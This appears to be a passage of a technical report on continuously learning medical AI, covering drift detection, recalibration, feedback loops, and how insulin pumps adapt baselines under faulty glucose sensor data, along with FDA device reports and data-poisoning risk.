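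The harm depends on the size of the batches. If each has 100 patients, the batch average for creatinine has a standard deviation of 0.02 mg/dL, so with a shift of one standard deviation the system spends ten batches learning an error of 0.02 mg/dL, which hardly matters. The analyser that reads 0.1 mg/dL too high produces a z of about 5, adds 4.5 to S per batch, and triggers the alarm on the second batch. Small shifts take the longest to detect, but an attacker willing to wait would choose them. A shift of half a standard deviation adds nothing to S on average, and random variation would take about 38 batches to set off the alarm.

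One remedy is to keep updates ten batches behind the data, which leaves the model always slightly out of date. Another is to use the chart to choose a checkpoint. The last time S was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the shift began, so the system can roll back to that point.

The reference data also affect which changes the chart detects. If the chart compares each month with a fixed year, it will eventually raise an alarm about any lasting change, even a harmless one. If it compares each month with the month before last, a drift of 0.1 standard deviations a month never produces a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations, however long the drift continues.

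### A change of record system

In 2008, the Boston hospital replaced the software that stored its intensive care records. The patients and their measurements didn't change, but every measurement that a model might use got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the old codes therefore received no heart rate data from the new records.

Nestor and colleagues replayed 21,877 intensive care stays and predicted from each patient's first day whether the patient would die in the unit. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, AUC fell by as much as 0.29. They then had experts sort the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, converting units of measurement where necessary, so that both codes for heart rate counted as the same measurement. After this grouping, AUC fell by at most 0.06.

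Automatic methods did not do as well. Compressing the codes into fewer numbers gave worse results than leaving them unchanged. Matching codes by their written descriptions helped some models but not others.

Most models that used the raw codes recovered slowly even when Nestor and colleagues retrained them every year on all past data, probably because the old codes still dominated that data. One network that handles missing values explicitly began to recover after about two years. A hospital that relied on updating would have had a poor model for years, whereas a missing-data check would have found the problem on the first day, when the missing rate for item 211 went to 100%.

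### Late and missed alarms

A new disease is a harder test of input screening than a new code. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) replayed 239,235 chest X-rays through a model that detects 14 kinds of abnormality. The X-rays were taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Each test used MMD to compare 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier one, using both the images and the model's predictions.

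The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but late in both cases. The model's average AUC hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed both changes. The labels used to calculate the AUC came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such a program too.

They also created artificial drifts by adding extra patients of one kind, this time with 4,000 X-rays on each side of the comparison. The test detected the change when an extra 5% of the patients were aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%. They could not explain the difference. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 X-rays, but with 500 it missed every increase they tried, up to 50%. A large hospital takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, and by then a system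 that updates every week has learned from most of them.

Changes within small groups of patients are the hardest to find, and sometimes nobody has recorded what defines the group. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of a program that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its makers test it on images from many places, but a hospital may use it mainly on patients from one ethnic group or with one type of camera. The program may work less well there than its published results suggest.

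In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues replayed the records of 143,049 patients on general wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals. Their model used 91 inputs to predict death within two weeks, and their monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's predictions. The two studies share three authors and some hospitals, so they are not fully independent.

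In February 2015, two of the hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, with a more sensitive one. The monitor did not raise an alarm, possibly because the new test barely changed the model's predictions. If so, the lack of an alarm was harmless for the locked model, but a learning system might still have slowly learned a different meaning for troponin.

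At another hospital, doctors began to order fewer tests for BNP, a sign of heart failure, and D-dimer, a sign of blood clots. Here the monitor did raise alarms, one for a change around 2015 and another for a change around 2018. The paper is inconsistent about which test changed first. With these changes, AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. No value in the records was wrong, so a range check would have found nothing, but a count of missing results should have shown the drop in testing.

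For COVID-19, the monitor detected no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. It detected one only with a moving 14-day window, in April 2020. Quieter months may have diluted the first wave in the longer comparison. But a moving window requires repeated tests, which produce more false alarms. Subasri and colleagues ran the test every day for 18 months. Even if nothing had changed, that would give about 27 false alarms at the 5% level and five or six at the 1% level. Because the windows overlap, the false alarms would come in clusters and look like real events.

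### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means two batches differ by more than chance would explain, but as the theory showed, the values alone may not reveal why. Kore and colleagues write that no automatic way of finding the cause of a drift is trustworthy. Staff have to look for it by splitting the batch by site, machine, ward and hour, and asking whether anyone has changed anything.

The alarm also doesn't show whether the change is harmful. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a more recent study of chest X-rays, treats whether a change is detectable, relevant to the task, or harmful as separate questions. It also examines what action is justified when monitors of the images and of the model's outputs disagree. For a learning system, the answer affects updates as well as current predictions, because the system should learn soon from a real clinical change but not at all from a fault.

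Subasri and colleagues had their system retrain on the previous 60 days of data whenever its monitor raised an alarm about a shift. They report that this worked better than updating at fixed intervals or using a locked model during the pandemic. Retraining immediately makes sense when the shift comes from a new disease, but if it comes from a broken interface, the system learns from faulty data, as happened with the cooling fan.

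The size of the reported benefit is also hard to believe. Subasri and colleagues state that AUC improved by 0.44 over the locked model. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the locked model's AUC must then have been 0.56 or lower, which is close to guessing. Yet they report AUCs between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses, on test data from 2019 and 2020. They also tried many settings for the updates and do not describe choosing among them on data from a separate period, so even if the figure is correct, it probably overstates the benefit.

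In one of the study's smaller results, updating on all patients worked better than updating only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly. This is further evidence against screens like the kidney model's, which keep only cases that agree with what the model already does.

### Recalibration with a guarantee

A system can also limit the damage from bad data by learning very little. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, leave the original model locked and put a small learning layer on top of it. In the simplest version, the layer has two parameters:

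p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ₀ − θ₁s))

where s is the original model's prediction, written as log-odds, and p is the corrected probability. With θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1, the layer changes nothing. With θ₀ = −0.7, it roughly halves every patient's odds, so a risk of 10% becomes 5.2% and a risk of 50% becomes 33%.

The layer starts with a prior, which is a belief about the parameters, and adjusts it after each patient's outcome. A tight prior around the original settings makes the layer slow to change. A second version also allows for occasional changes in the best settings.

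The guarantee concerns regret, the extra loss compared with some alternative. One limit compares the learning system with the locked model, and so measures the risk of updating at all. For the simpler version it has the form

average extra loss ≤ (d/T) · log(1 + T/d)

apart from constants, where d is the number of parameters in the layer and T the number of patients. With 2 parameters and 500 patients, the right-hand side is 0.022. With 100 parameters it is 0.36, which is of little use when the locked model's average loss in one of their simulations was only 0.58. Another limit compares the system with the best sequence of corrections that anyone could have chosen in hindsight, to make sure that it does not simply stand still.

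These limits hold however the data arise, even if an opponent chooses every record. But they don't protect against poisoned outcome records, because the loss compares predictions with outcomes as recorded. If someone deletes half the diagnoses of a rare disease, the layer learns to halve everyone's odds. Its predictions then agree well with the false records, and the guarantee still holds. Feng and colleagues state that their method assumes a hospital can measure the true outcomes.

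The replay used 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital from 2012 to 2020. The model predicted chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that doctors diagnosed in 2,756 of these admissions. The table gives AUC and a calibration error that is 0 when the predicted risks match the observed rates.

| System | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 0.904 | 1.526 |
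| Two-parameter layer, fixed settings assumed | 0.906 | 0.693 |
| Two-parameter layer, changing settings allowed | 0.907 | 0.450 |
| Layer combining the locked model with a regularly retrained one | 0.925 | 0.482 |
| Retrained model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 |

The last two rows have almost the same AUC, but only the combined system has a guarantee. It can fall back on the locked model if retraining goes wrong. Feng and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the retrained model suddenly began learning from only the last 30 patients. The combined system also got worse at first, but then shifted its weight back towards the locked model and recovered.

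Most of the improvement from the two-parameter layer came from lowering the predicted risks over the years as the rate of COPD diagnoses fell. The replay can't show whether fewer patients had the disease or doctors had started to code it less often. If doctors were coding it less often, the layer adjusted to a change in record-keeping.

The guarantee covers only the average loss. Feng and colleagues allowed extra loss of up to 5% of the locked model's. Over 500 patients, this would permit twice the usual loss for 25 patients in a row, provided that the rest did no worse than before. The guarantee doesn't cover each group of patients unless the hospital runs a separate layer for each one. In a simulation where two groups made up 20% and 80% of patients, a shared layer cut the smaller group's calibration error from 1.37 to 0.59 and the larger group's from 0.61 to 0.18.

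A replay of COVID-19 patients' records also found that a very small update can be enough. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that checked their calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moving this window forward by 500 patients at a time. The models updated themselves when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. All the updating methods gave similar AUCs, and adjusting a single parameter, the equivalent of θ₀, worked almost as well as adjusting two. A system with one adjustable parameter can't learn a backdoor, but someone who falsifies enough outcomes can still make every prediction too high or too low.

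Such a monitor can't detect a fault until the outcomes are known. These models predicted survival over 28 days, so a fault would have continued for about four weeks before it could affect the calibration figures. Models also need repeated updating. Tanner (2024) notes that a model can deteriorate again after an update, and that no single updating method has proved best in every setting.

### When a useful warning looks like a false alarm

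In all these replays, the outcome was the same whatever the model predicted. Once doctors act on the predictions, this is no longer so.

Suppose a model warns that 100 patients are likely to deteriorate, and without treatment 60 of them would. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those deteriorations, so 20 patients still deteriorate. In the records, 80 of the 100 warnings look like false alarms, even though 40 of them led to treatment that prevented harm.

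Let r be the risk without treatment, a the share of warnings that doctors act on, and e the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. If the doctors choose which warnings to act on at random, the recorded risk is

r(1 − ae)

which here is 0.6 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.2. A model that retrains on these records learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If it warns only above 30%, it stops warning about them. In the next batch, nobody treats them early and 60 deteriorate. The model then learns the 60% again and resumes its warnings, which leads back to 20%. The patients in every second batch lose the benefit of the model.

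No screen described so far would stop this, because the blood results are correct and the 40 patients did stay well. A screen for labels that don't fit the inputs might flag some of these patients, but it would be mistaking correct records for errors. A trial update would make things worse if the test set came from the same period, because the updated model, which predicts 20%, would fit the test labels better than the old one, which correctly predicts 60%. A rule that rolls back any model whose measured performance falls could even remove a model because it was working.

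### Simulated feedback loops

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) reported that nobody had yet observed feedback loops in healthcare, although researchers had described them in predictive policing. The evidence on medical models still comes largely from simulations, which use real patients' records but change the outcomes according to assumed rules.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a loop in the opposite direction. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies, so the record matches the prediction. The simulation used about 31,000 intensive care stays from the Boston hospital, recorded between 1996 and 2019, with a death rate of about 10%. The model started with a false-positive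 rate of 20%.

Of every 1,000 of these patients, about 100 die and 900 survive, and the model wrongly flags 180 of the survivors. If doctors trust the model completely, the simulation relabels all 180 as deaths. The next update then trains on 280 patients labeled as deaths, 180 of whom survived.

The false-positive rate rose as the updates continued. In a test with a simple linear model, AUC stayed steady throughout. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but its cutoff between high and low risk was increasingly misplaced. A model updated every year did much better than a locked one without the loop, but worse with it.

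The method of updating made a large difference. A single small step on the newest batch, which is how many continuous learners work, gave the fastest rise. Retraining on all the data, including the original training set, gave one of the slowest, because the many correct labels limited how much the model changed. Retraining on only the past year was among the worst choices. Adam and colleagues point out that this same method was the best choice in Nestor and colleagues' replay, because it adapted fastest to the new record system. A hospital that uses it to recover quickly from a software change therefore becomes more vulnerable to a feedback loop.

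Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case. If 28% of patients in a unit died instead of 10%, staff would notice without a statistical test. But if doctors followed only one in twenty of the false alarms, there would be 9 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. That is about the size of ordinary random variation in a batch of 1,000, so a control chart would need many batches to detect it. When doctors in the simulation trusted the model less, false positives rose much more slowly.

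They suggest looking for a suspicious improvement in the model's measured performance. Suppose the model correctly predicted 70 of 100 deaths before anyone used it. If doctors then trust it fully, it appears to have predicted 250 of 280 deaths, so its sensitivity rises from 70% to 89% even though the model is no better. In the loop where treatment prevents the bad outcome, the model would instead seem to get worse as soon as doctors started using it.

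They also tried leaving suspect records out of the update. Removing every patient the model had flagged worked best, and came closest to removing exactly the false labels. Removing a random selection of the extra deaths was nearly as good. Removing the deaths the model was least confident about did worse than random removal. They caution that the best method also improved AUC when there was no feedback loop, so its success may depend on this dataset.

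Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated a feedback loop in which a model's predictions lead to effective treatment, and the model is then retrained on the changed outcomes. They used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, and varied how often doctors followed the advice and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. If these are percentage points, a unit with 900 survivors would get 81 to 351 more false alarms.

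A model can also lose accuracy when another model helps doctors treat patients successfully. When Vaid and colleagues built the death model after a hospital had started using a model for kidney injury, the death model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. They found no updating method that worked in every case. The ranges are wide because the results depend on how closely doctors follow the models' advice and how well they can treat the patients, and a hospital rarely knows either in advance.

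### Breaking the loop

The least controversial remedy is to keep a log. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where many of Vaid's team work, quotes him in its announcement of the study as recommending that health systems track patients affected by predictions. The log should record each prediction, whether a clinician saw it and what the clinician then did. It has to cover every model in the hospital, because of results like the one with the kidney model.

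Logging takes some effort and storage, and it raises few ethical problems beyond the usual privacy concerns. But it doesn't recover the missing information. In the example with the 100 warnings, the log shows that doctors treated all 100 patients, but not which 40 would have deteriorated without treatment. The hospital can leave these patients out of the update, as Adam and colleagues did, but then the model learns mostly from patients at low risk and gets no data on whether its warnings are still right.

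Counting treatment itself as a bad outcome, on the grounds that doctors treat patients who are getting worse, would turn every false alarm that a doctor acts on into a confirmed case. This would recreate Adam and colleagues' loop. In the example, the 100 patients would have a recorded risk of 100%.

A comparison group provides the missing outcomes. Feng and colleagues mention choosing some patients at random and giving their doctors no prediction. If the hospital withholds 10 of the 100 warnings, about 6 of those 10 patients will deteriorate, which shows that the untreated risk is still near 60%. But with 10 patients, the standard error is 15 percentage points. To reduce it to 5 points, the hospital would have to withhold 96 warnings. If no doctor noticed the danger unaided, about 38 more of these patients would deteriorate than if their doctors had seen the warnings.

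Withholding warnings at random is hard to defend once the hospital has good evidence that they help. It is easier to defend before then, when nobody knows whether the advice does more good than harm. Adam and colleagues raise a different objection, that doctors may stop trusting a system that treats two similar patients differently. A hospital could limit the harm by withholding only predictions close to the warning threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would then learn nothing about the patients at highest risk. It could also introduce the system one ward at a time and use the remaining wards for comparison. This deprives nobody of a warning they would otherwise have had, but the wards may have different patients, and the comparison ends when the last ward joins.

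The third approach is to model the treatment. Suppose doctors act on 80 of the 100 warnings. The other 20 patients show what happens without treatment, so the update can give each of them a weight of 5 to stand for all 100. If the doctors' choice was effectively random, about 12 of the 20 will deteriorate, giving the correct estimate of 60%. But doctors usually have reasons. If they left untreated the patients who looked well, perhaps only 5 of the 20 will deteriorate, and the estimate will be 25%. To correct for this, the hospital has to record whatever the doctors based their decisions on, including things they rarely write down, such as how the patient looked. The approach doesn't work if doctors treat everyone, because it relies on data from untreated patients.

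The weights also make bad data more harmful. One false outcome changes the estimated risk by 1 percentage point among 100 equally weighted patients, but by 5 points among the 20 untreated patients. An attacker who could find out which patients were in this group, or in the random comparison group, would need far fewer false records to shift the estimate. A hospital that uses either method should keep who is in these groups secret as far as patient care allows, and have someone check these patients' outcomes by hand before the update.

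## Reports from devices and hospitals in use

Insulin pumps are the best-documented medical systems that already change their own parameters while patients use them. Unlike replays, reports on these pumps describe actual products and faults that have reached patients. But makers disclose little about how the pumps learn, so readers mostly have to infer how bad data affects the learning.

### Which systems learn now

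The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA reviews a device once and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A maker that wants to change a device generally has to apply again, unless the FDA has already accepted a plan for the change. These rules favour locked models. By 2022, Canada had not authorised any medical device with continuously learning AI.

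Automated insulin delivery is an exception. A sensor under the skin reports the patient's glucose every few minutes, and a program uses the readings to set the dose from a pump. Beta Bionics makes one such system, the iLet. The company's summary of the dosing software, published by FDA (2023), describes "lifelong adaptive learning". The program starts with only the patient's weight, then adapts the steady background supply (basal insulin), corrections for high glucose, and doses for meals.

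Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) state in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* that the insulin delivery systems on the market do not use machine learning, though some predict glucose with a mathematical model. For screening, the type of algorithm matters less than whether data collected during use change the numbers that set later doses. They do in both the iLet and Insulet's Omnipod 5, so both count as learning medical systems here.

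It is harder to tell what other devices do. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 devices that use machine learning and had to guess the type of algorithm in eight.

### What Omnipod 5 learns

Omnipod 5 delivers insulin from a Pod, a disposable pump that sticks to the skin for up to three days. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) describes how the program adjusts delivery on two timescales. Every five minutes, it raises, lowers or pauses the insulin according to the current glucose reading and a prediction for the next hour. These adjustments start from a baseline rate that stays the same for the life of the Pod. At each Pod change, the program sets a new baseline from the patient's recent total daily insulin, which includes meal doses and insulin delivered in manual mode. Only the change in baseline is an update as this report uses the term.

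The first Pod has no history, so the program estimates the daily insulin total from the basal rates that the patient or clinician entered. It switches to the patient's history at the next Pod change if it has at least 48 hours of data. The 48-hour rule checks the amount of data but not whether the data are correct.

Sources differ on how far back the program looks. The German and Austrian guideline *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports* describes a weighted average in which the last four or five Pods, or 12 to 15 days, count most. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a European and international position statement, gives a fading memory of six days. Insulet refers to the "last few Pods" and the "past few weeks", without giving the weights.

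In Insulet's main study, 240 people with type 1 diabetes used the system for three months. Average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell from 7.67% to 6.99% in children and from 7.16% to 6.78% in adolescents and adults. A laboratory measured HbA1c from blood, so a faulty glucose sensor could not have created a false improvement. But the study had no control group and did not test the adaptation separately, so it can't show how the baseline responds to bad readings.

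### How a glucose sensor goes wrong

A glucose sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells rather than in the blood. If a patient sleeps on the sensor, the reading can fall sharply under the pressure and then recover when the patient turns over. A sensor can also drift, so that its readings move slowly away from the true level, or lose its connection to the pump.

Some substances that patients take can cause sensor errors. Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric*, which reproduces an FDA decision summary on the Omnipod 5 program, lists hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell disease, which can make Dexcom sensors read too high. It also lists vitamin C, which can do the same to the FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus at more than 1,000 mg a day. The readings stay wrong for as long as the patient keeps taking the substance, even if the sensor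 is replaced.

Manufacturing faults can affect many patients at once. Abbott (2025) announced in November that internal tests had found some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors giving falsely low glucose readings. About three million sensors were affected, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths*. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. An earlier recall was for falsely high readings, with two reported injuries (Epocrates, *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled*, 2024).

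Omnipod 5 works with the Libre 3 Plus, so the 2025 sensor fault could have affected a learning system. FDA's notice doesn't give the number of injured patients who used automated pumps. It includes instructions for finding and replacing the faulty sensors, but it doesn't mention doses that a pump may have learned from their readings.

### From a false low to a lower dose

Insulet warns that falsely low readings can stop insulin for too long, leading to high blood sugar, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, or death. It also says that the baseline depends on the total insulin delivered. This implies that a false low reduces the next baseline if nothing removes or corrects the data from the affected hours, though Insulet does not state this.

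Suppose a patient uses 40 units a day, half of it as background insulin. If pressure on the sensor stops the background supply for two hours, the pump delivers 1.67 fewer units. This is 1.4% of the Pod's three-day total. To estimate the effect on learning, let T be the learned daily total and I the average daily insulin from the latest Pod:

T_new = (1 − η)T + ηI

This is the running mean from the earlier creatinine example. Insulet does not publish its formula, but with η = 0.25, the last five Pods carry 76% of the weight, which roughly fits the German and Austrian guideline. T then falls from 40 to 39.86, a change too small to matter. The pump may also make up some of the missing insulin once the reading recovers.

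A lasting sensor fault is more serious because one sensor can affect several updates. Insulet lists a compatible sensor that lasts 15 days, long enough for five Pods. If that sensor reads low throughout and the patient gets 36 units a day instead of 40, T falls to 36.95 after five updates. After five more Pods with a good sensor, T rises to 39.28.

With the six-day memory in the position statement, η might be about 0.5. T would then fall further, to 36.13, but recover to 39.88 over the next five Pods. In both cases, the patient's other doses still respond to the sensor, so a baseline 8% too low does not mean the patient gets 8% too little insulin.

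Missing data can have a similar effect. The program cannot track insulin that a patient injects separately. If someone injects 4 of their 40 daily units by hand, the program may count only 36, even though every dose it recorded is correct.

The iLet also learns from what patients tell it about meals. They describe each meal as having the usual amount of carbohydrate, more than usual, or less, and this description works like a label. According to FDA, the program learns over time to respond to the individual's needs. If a patient often announces a usual meal and then eats half of it, glucose will tend to fall afterwards, and the program could learn to give too little insulin for a real usual meal. Beta Bionics does not publish enough of the method to show how quickly this might happen.

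### What limits the error

The iLet also limits the dose directly. Its basal rate cannot exceed 11.5 units an hour, and the device can give at most 3 units automatically in response to a sensor reading. If the sensor stops working, the patient can enter fingerstick measurements, and the limit for an automatic dose rises to 6 units. The program treats these measurements as sensor data, so a typing error could cause a larger automatic dose than a false sensor reading could.

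*Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that Omnipod 5 can deliver at most four times its baseline rate, but the pump also learns that baseline. If half of the learned daily total goes into the baseline, the maximum is 3.33 units an hour for a daily total of 40 units and 3.08 for a total of 36.95. A long run of false low readings would therefore reduce both the usual dose and the largest dose available to correct it, while false highs would raise both. The screen that re-centred on its own estimate had the same weakness, although *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the pump also has limits on how far it can adapt upwards.

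If the Pod receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it enters a limited state and uses either the learned basal rate or the rate the patient or clinician entered, whichever is lower. The entered rate works like a locked model running beside the learning one. If the learned rate is 1.1 units an hour and the entered rate is 0.8, the patient gets 0.8. If falsely low glucose readings have reduced the learned rate to 0.7, the patient gets 0.7. The rule therefore protects against a learned rate that is too high but not one that is too low. This priority is sensible because too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours.

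Insulet tells patients to switch to manual mode if they suspect the sensor is wrong. This stops wrong readings from controlling the dose, but the insulin given before the switch still counts towards the next baseline. In its description of the adaptation, Insulet mentions no way to remove a suspect day. It does say that the history resets after a gap of 30 days or more between Pods, and the program then starts again from the entered basal rates.

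A reset can also help when a patient's needs really change in a way their history cannot predict. Insulin needs rise during pregnancy and fall suddenly at birth. The review of pregnancies describes two women whose Omnipod pumps were reset to their pre-pregnancy settings before delivery. Neither had dangerously low blood sugar afterwards, but two patients are too few to show that the reset prevented it. In its summary, the FDA advises against using Omnipod 5 during pregnancy because nobody has evaluated its safety for pregnant women.

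### Comparing the sensor with a prediction

Omnipod 5 has an alarm for when glucose does not respond to insulin as expected. If the pump has paused insulin for a long time and the reading is still low, or has delivered the maximum for a long time and the reading is still high, the alarm prompts the patient to check their glucose with a fingerstick. A blocked pump or an untreated low can also set off the alarm, so the patient needs the fingerstick to identify a sensor fault.

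According to FDA's summary, Insulet lengthened the delay before the alarm from one hour to two and let patients stay in automated mode after acknowledging it. In newer Pods, an alarm for a low reading puts the pump in its limited state until the patient acknowledges it. A longer delay should reduce unnecessary alarms but lets a false reading control the dose for longer. Insulet doesn't give a detection rate or false-alarm rate in its description of the alarm.

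A more sensitive method checks every reading. A model of the patient predicts the next glucose value from earlier readings, insulin doses and meals. The detector then computes

r = (y − ŷ) / σ

where y is the sensor reading, ŷ is the prediction, and σ is the usual size of the prediction error. Suppose the sensor reads 120 mg/dL at 2:00, and the model predicts 118 for 2:05 with a usual error of 5. If the next reading is 85, r is −6.6, so the detector flags it.

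With a cut-off of 3 and normally distributed errors, a sensor that reports every five minutes would cause about 0.8 false alarms a day. Requiring two flagged readings in a row adds five minutes of delay and, if the errors were independent, would reduce this to one false alarm every 16 months. In practice the errors are not independent. If the patient eats without entering the meal or goes for a run, several predictions in a row will be wrong in the same direction, and the detector would flag correct readings.

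Slow drift is harder to detect. A sensor that drifts down by 2 mg/dL an hour moves by only 0.17 mg/dL between readings, but after a day it is 48 mg/dL too low. Each prediction starts from the sensor's own recent readings, so it drifts along with them. Predicting several hours ahead would give the drift more time to show, but unrecorded meals and exercise make long predictions much less accurate. A fingerstick avoids this problem because it measures glucose independently of the sensor.

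Omnipod 5's alarm can miss this kind of fault too. If a sensor reads 40 mg/dL too low but still rises and falls with glucose, the pump can bring the reading to a target of 110 while the true level is 150. The reading responds as expected, so nothing triggers the alarm.

Checking data before a Pod update should be easier than checking a reading before the next dose. The pump has to respond to a possible low within minutes, but the next baseline may not be due for another two days, and by then the later readings are available. Suppose readings taken five minutes apart are 120, 118, 72, 68, 70 and 117. At the third reading the fall could be real, but the sudden recovery at the sixth makes pressure on the sensor a much more likely explanation.

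A learning insulin pump could pause insulin at the first low reading and still set aside that hour's data before updating itself. Deleting the false readings would not be enough for a system that learns from doses, because the pause would still lower the daily total. The system would have to leave that hour out of the average or estimate the dose it would otherwise have given. Insulet does not disclose whether Omnipod 5 does either.

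Most faults in one patient's pump affect only that patient's baseline, but makers also use data from many patients when they change a product. To support a new, lower glucose target for Omnipod 5, Insulet used records from 32,332 people to validate simulated patients and predict the results of the change. The FDA cleared the new target in December 2025 without a new clinical study. In these records, a sensor that reads too low makes high glucose look normal, so a manufacturing fault like the one in the Libre sensors could bias a decision about every user's device.

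### Safety reports filed with FDA

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Device makers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions, while patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. Researchers searched the database for reports on devices they could confirm used machine learning. They found 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021, covering 25 devices. Two reviewers classified each report by cause and consequence.

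| Main problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The device captured no data | 203 | 76% |
| The device captured wrong or poor data | 15 | 6% |
| The algorithm or other software failed | 28 | 11% |
| A person entered wrong data or settings | 11 | 4% |
| A person used the device for the wrong purpose or did not follow its advice | 7 | 3% |
| The device did not display its results | 1 | less than 1% |

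The categories add up to 265, one fewer than the total of 266 reports. The first two rows, 218 reports or 82%, are problems with data input. Mitra and colleagues cite this as over 80% of events and use it to argue that false input is a serious threat. However, most of these reports describe machines that broke down, stopped in the middle of a scan or moved unexpectedly. One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. A scan that was never recorded cannot add false data to a model's training, although missing scans could bias a later update. Only the 15 reports of wrong or poor data resemble the problem that screening is meant to solve.

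Patients were harmed in 43 cases (16%), and another 175 reports described hazards that could have caused harm. Only 18 reports described mistakes by users, but 10 of those (56%) involved harm, about four times the rate for device problems.

In one report directly relevant to insulin pumps, a fault made a dosing program misreport the patient's total daily insulin, the quantity Omnipod 5 uses to set its baseline. The program was not known to learn from that number. If a program did learn from it, the fault could affect later doses even after the maker had repaired the display.

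These counts cannot show how often learning systems fail. MAUDE does not record how many people use each device, and the search ended before FDA cleared the iLet in 2023. The researchers also left out glucose sensors and meters, which contain no machine learning, even though other programs may learn from their readings. Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and nobody could check the causes independently.

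### When the data behind a working model change

The same reports include a configuration error in software for planning radiotherapy, which uses a calibration curve to convert the brightness of a CT scan into tissue density. Someone defined the curve using the wrong kind of density, and seven patients received more radiation than intended. Checking each patient's scan might not have found the error, because the scans were correct, but scanning a test object of known density could have.

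In another report, a planning program had trouble importing CT scans from the hospital's radiology system. The conversion error in Suining was more dangerous for a learning system than this kind of visible failure, because it produced a number that the hospital's software accepted.

Correct data can also cause problems when the patient population changes. At 24 US hospitals, alerts from a sepsis model more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 admissions. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and the new virus made it hard for the model to identify bacterial sepsis. A screen based on earlier patients might have quarantined many of the COVID-19 records as unusual. Including them all in an update would have caused a different problem if doctors had not yet agreed on how to label them.

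The model's maker reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, but an outside test of the model in use found 0.63. If a hospital had based its rollback limit on the maker's figure, the model might have fallen below that limit before learning from any new records. Each hospital would therefore have to measure the model's starting performance on its own patients.

The replays from Boston and Toronto showed how changes in codes and laboratory tests could affect a model, but researchers found those effects afterwards in old records. No hospital appears to have published an account of routinely screening data before retraining a clinical model that gives the number of records quarantined and the reasons. There are therefore no real figures for checking the earlier estimate of review time or whether staff keep up with the alarms.

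### No confirmed poisoning in use

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a clinical model that was being used to treat patients. This is some evidence against frequent, obvious attacks, but much weaker evidence against rare or subtle ones.

One reason is that attackers have had few targets. Most medical models are locked, and an insulin pump learns mainly from one person. An attacker who already controls the pump's sensor can cause an overdose directly with a false high reading, so slowly changing the pump's baseline through false readings would be an awkward way to cause harm. Mitra and colleagues concentrate on false inputs to a finished model for a similar reason, calling them the easiest attacks to carry out and the hardest to detect.

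Even a correctly filed report might also fail to distinguish an attack from a fault, because FDA's event types in MAUDE are death, injury, malfunction and other. Some hospital software never enters this system. According to the Congressional Research Service, US law does not treat certain decision-support programs as medical devices if they let clinicians review the basis for their advice. A hospital could retrain such a program every month without producing a device report.

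Finally, an attack can be reported only if someone recognises it. Staff may mistake it for drift, as IMDRF warns, and retrain the model or roll it back without looking for a cause. If each attack had a 5% chance of being recognised and made public, ten independent attacks would leave no public record about 60% of the time. The 5% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure.

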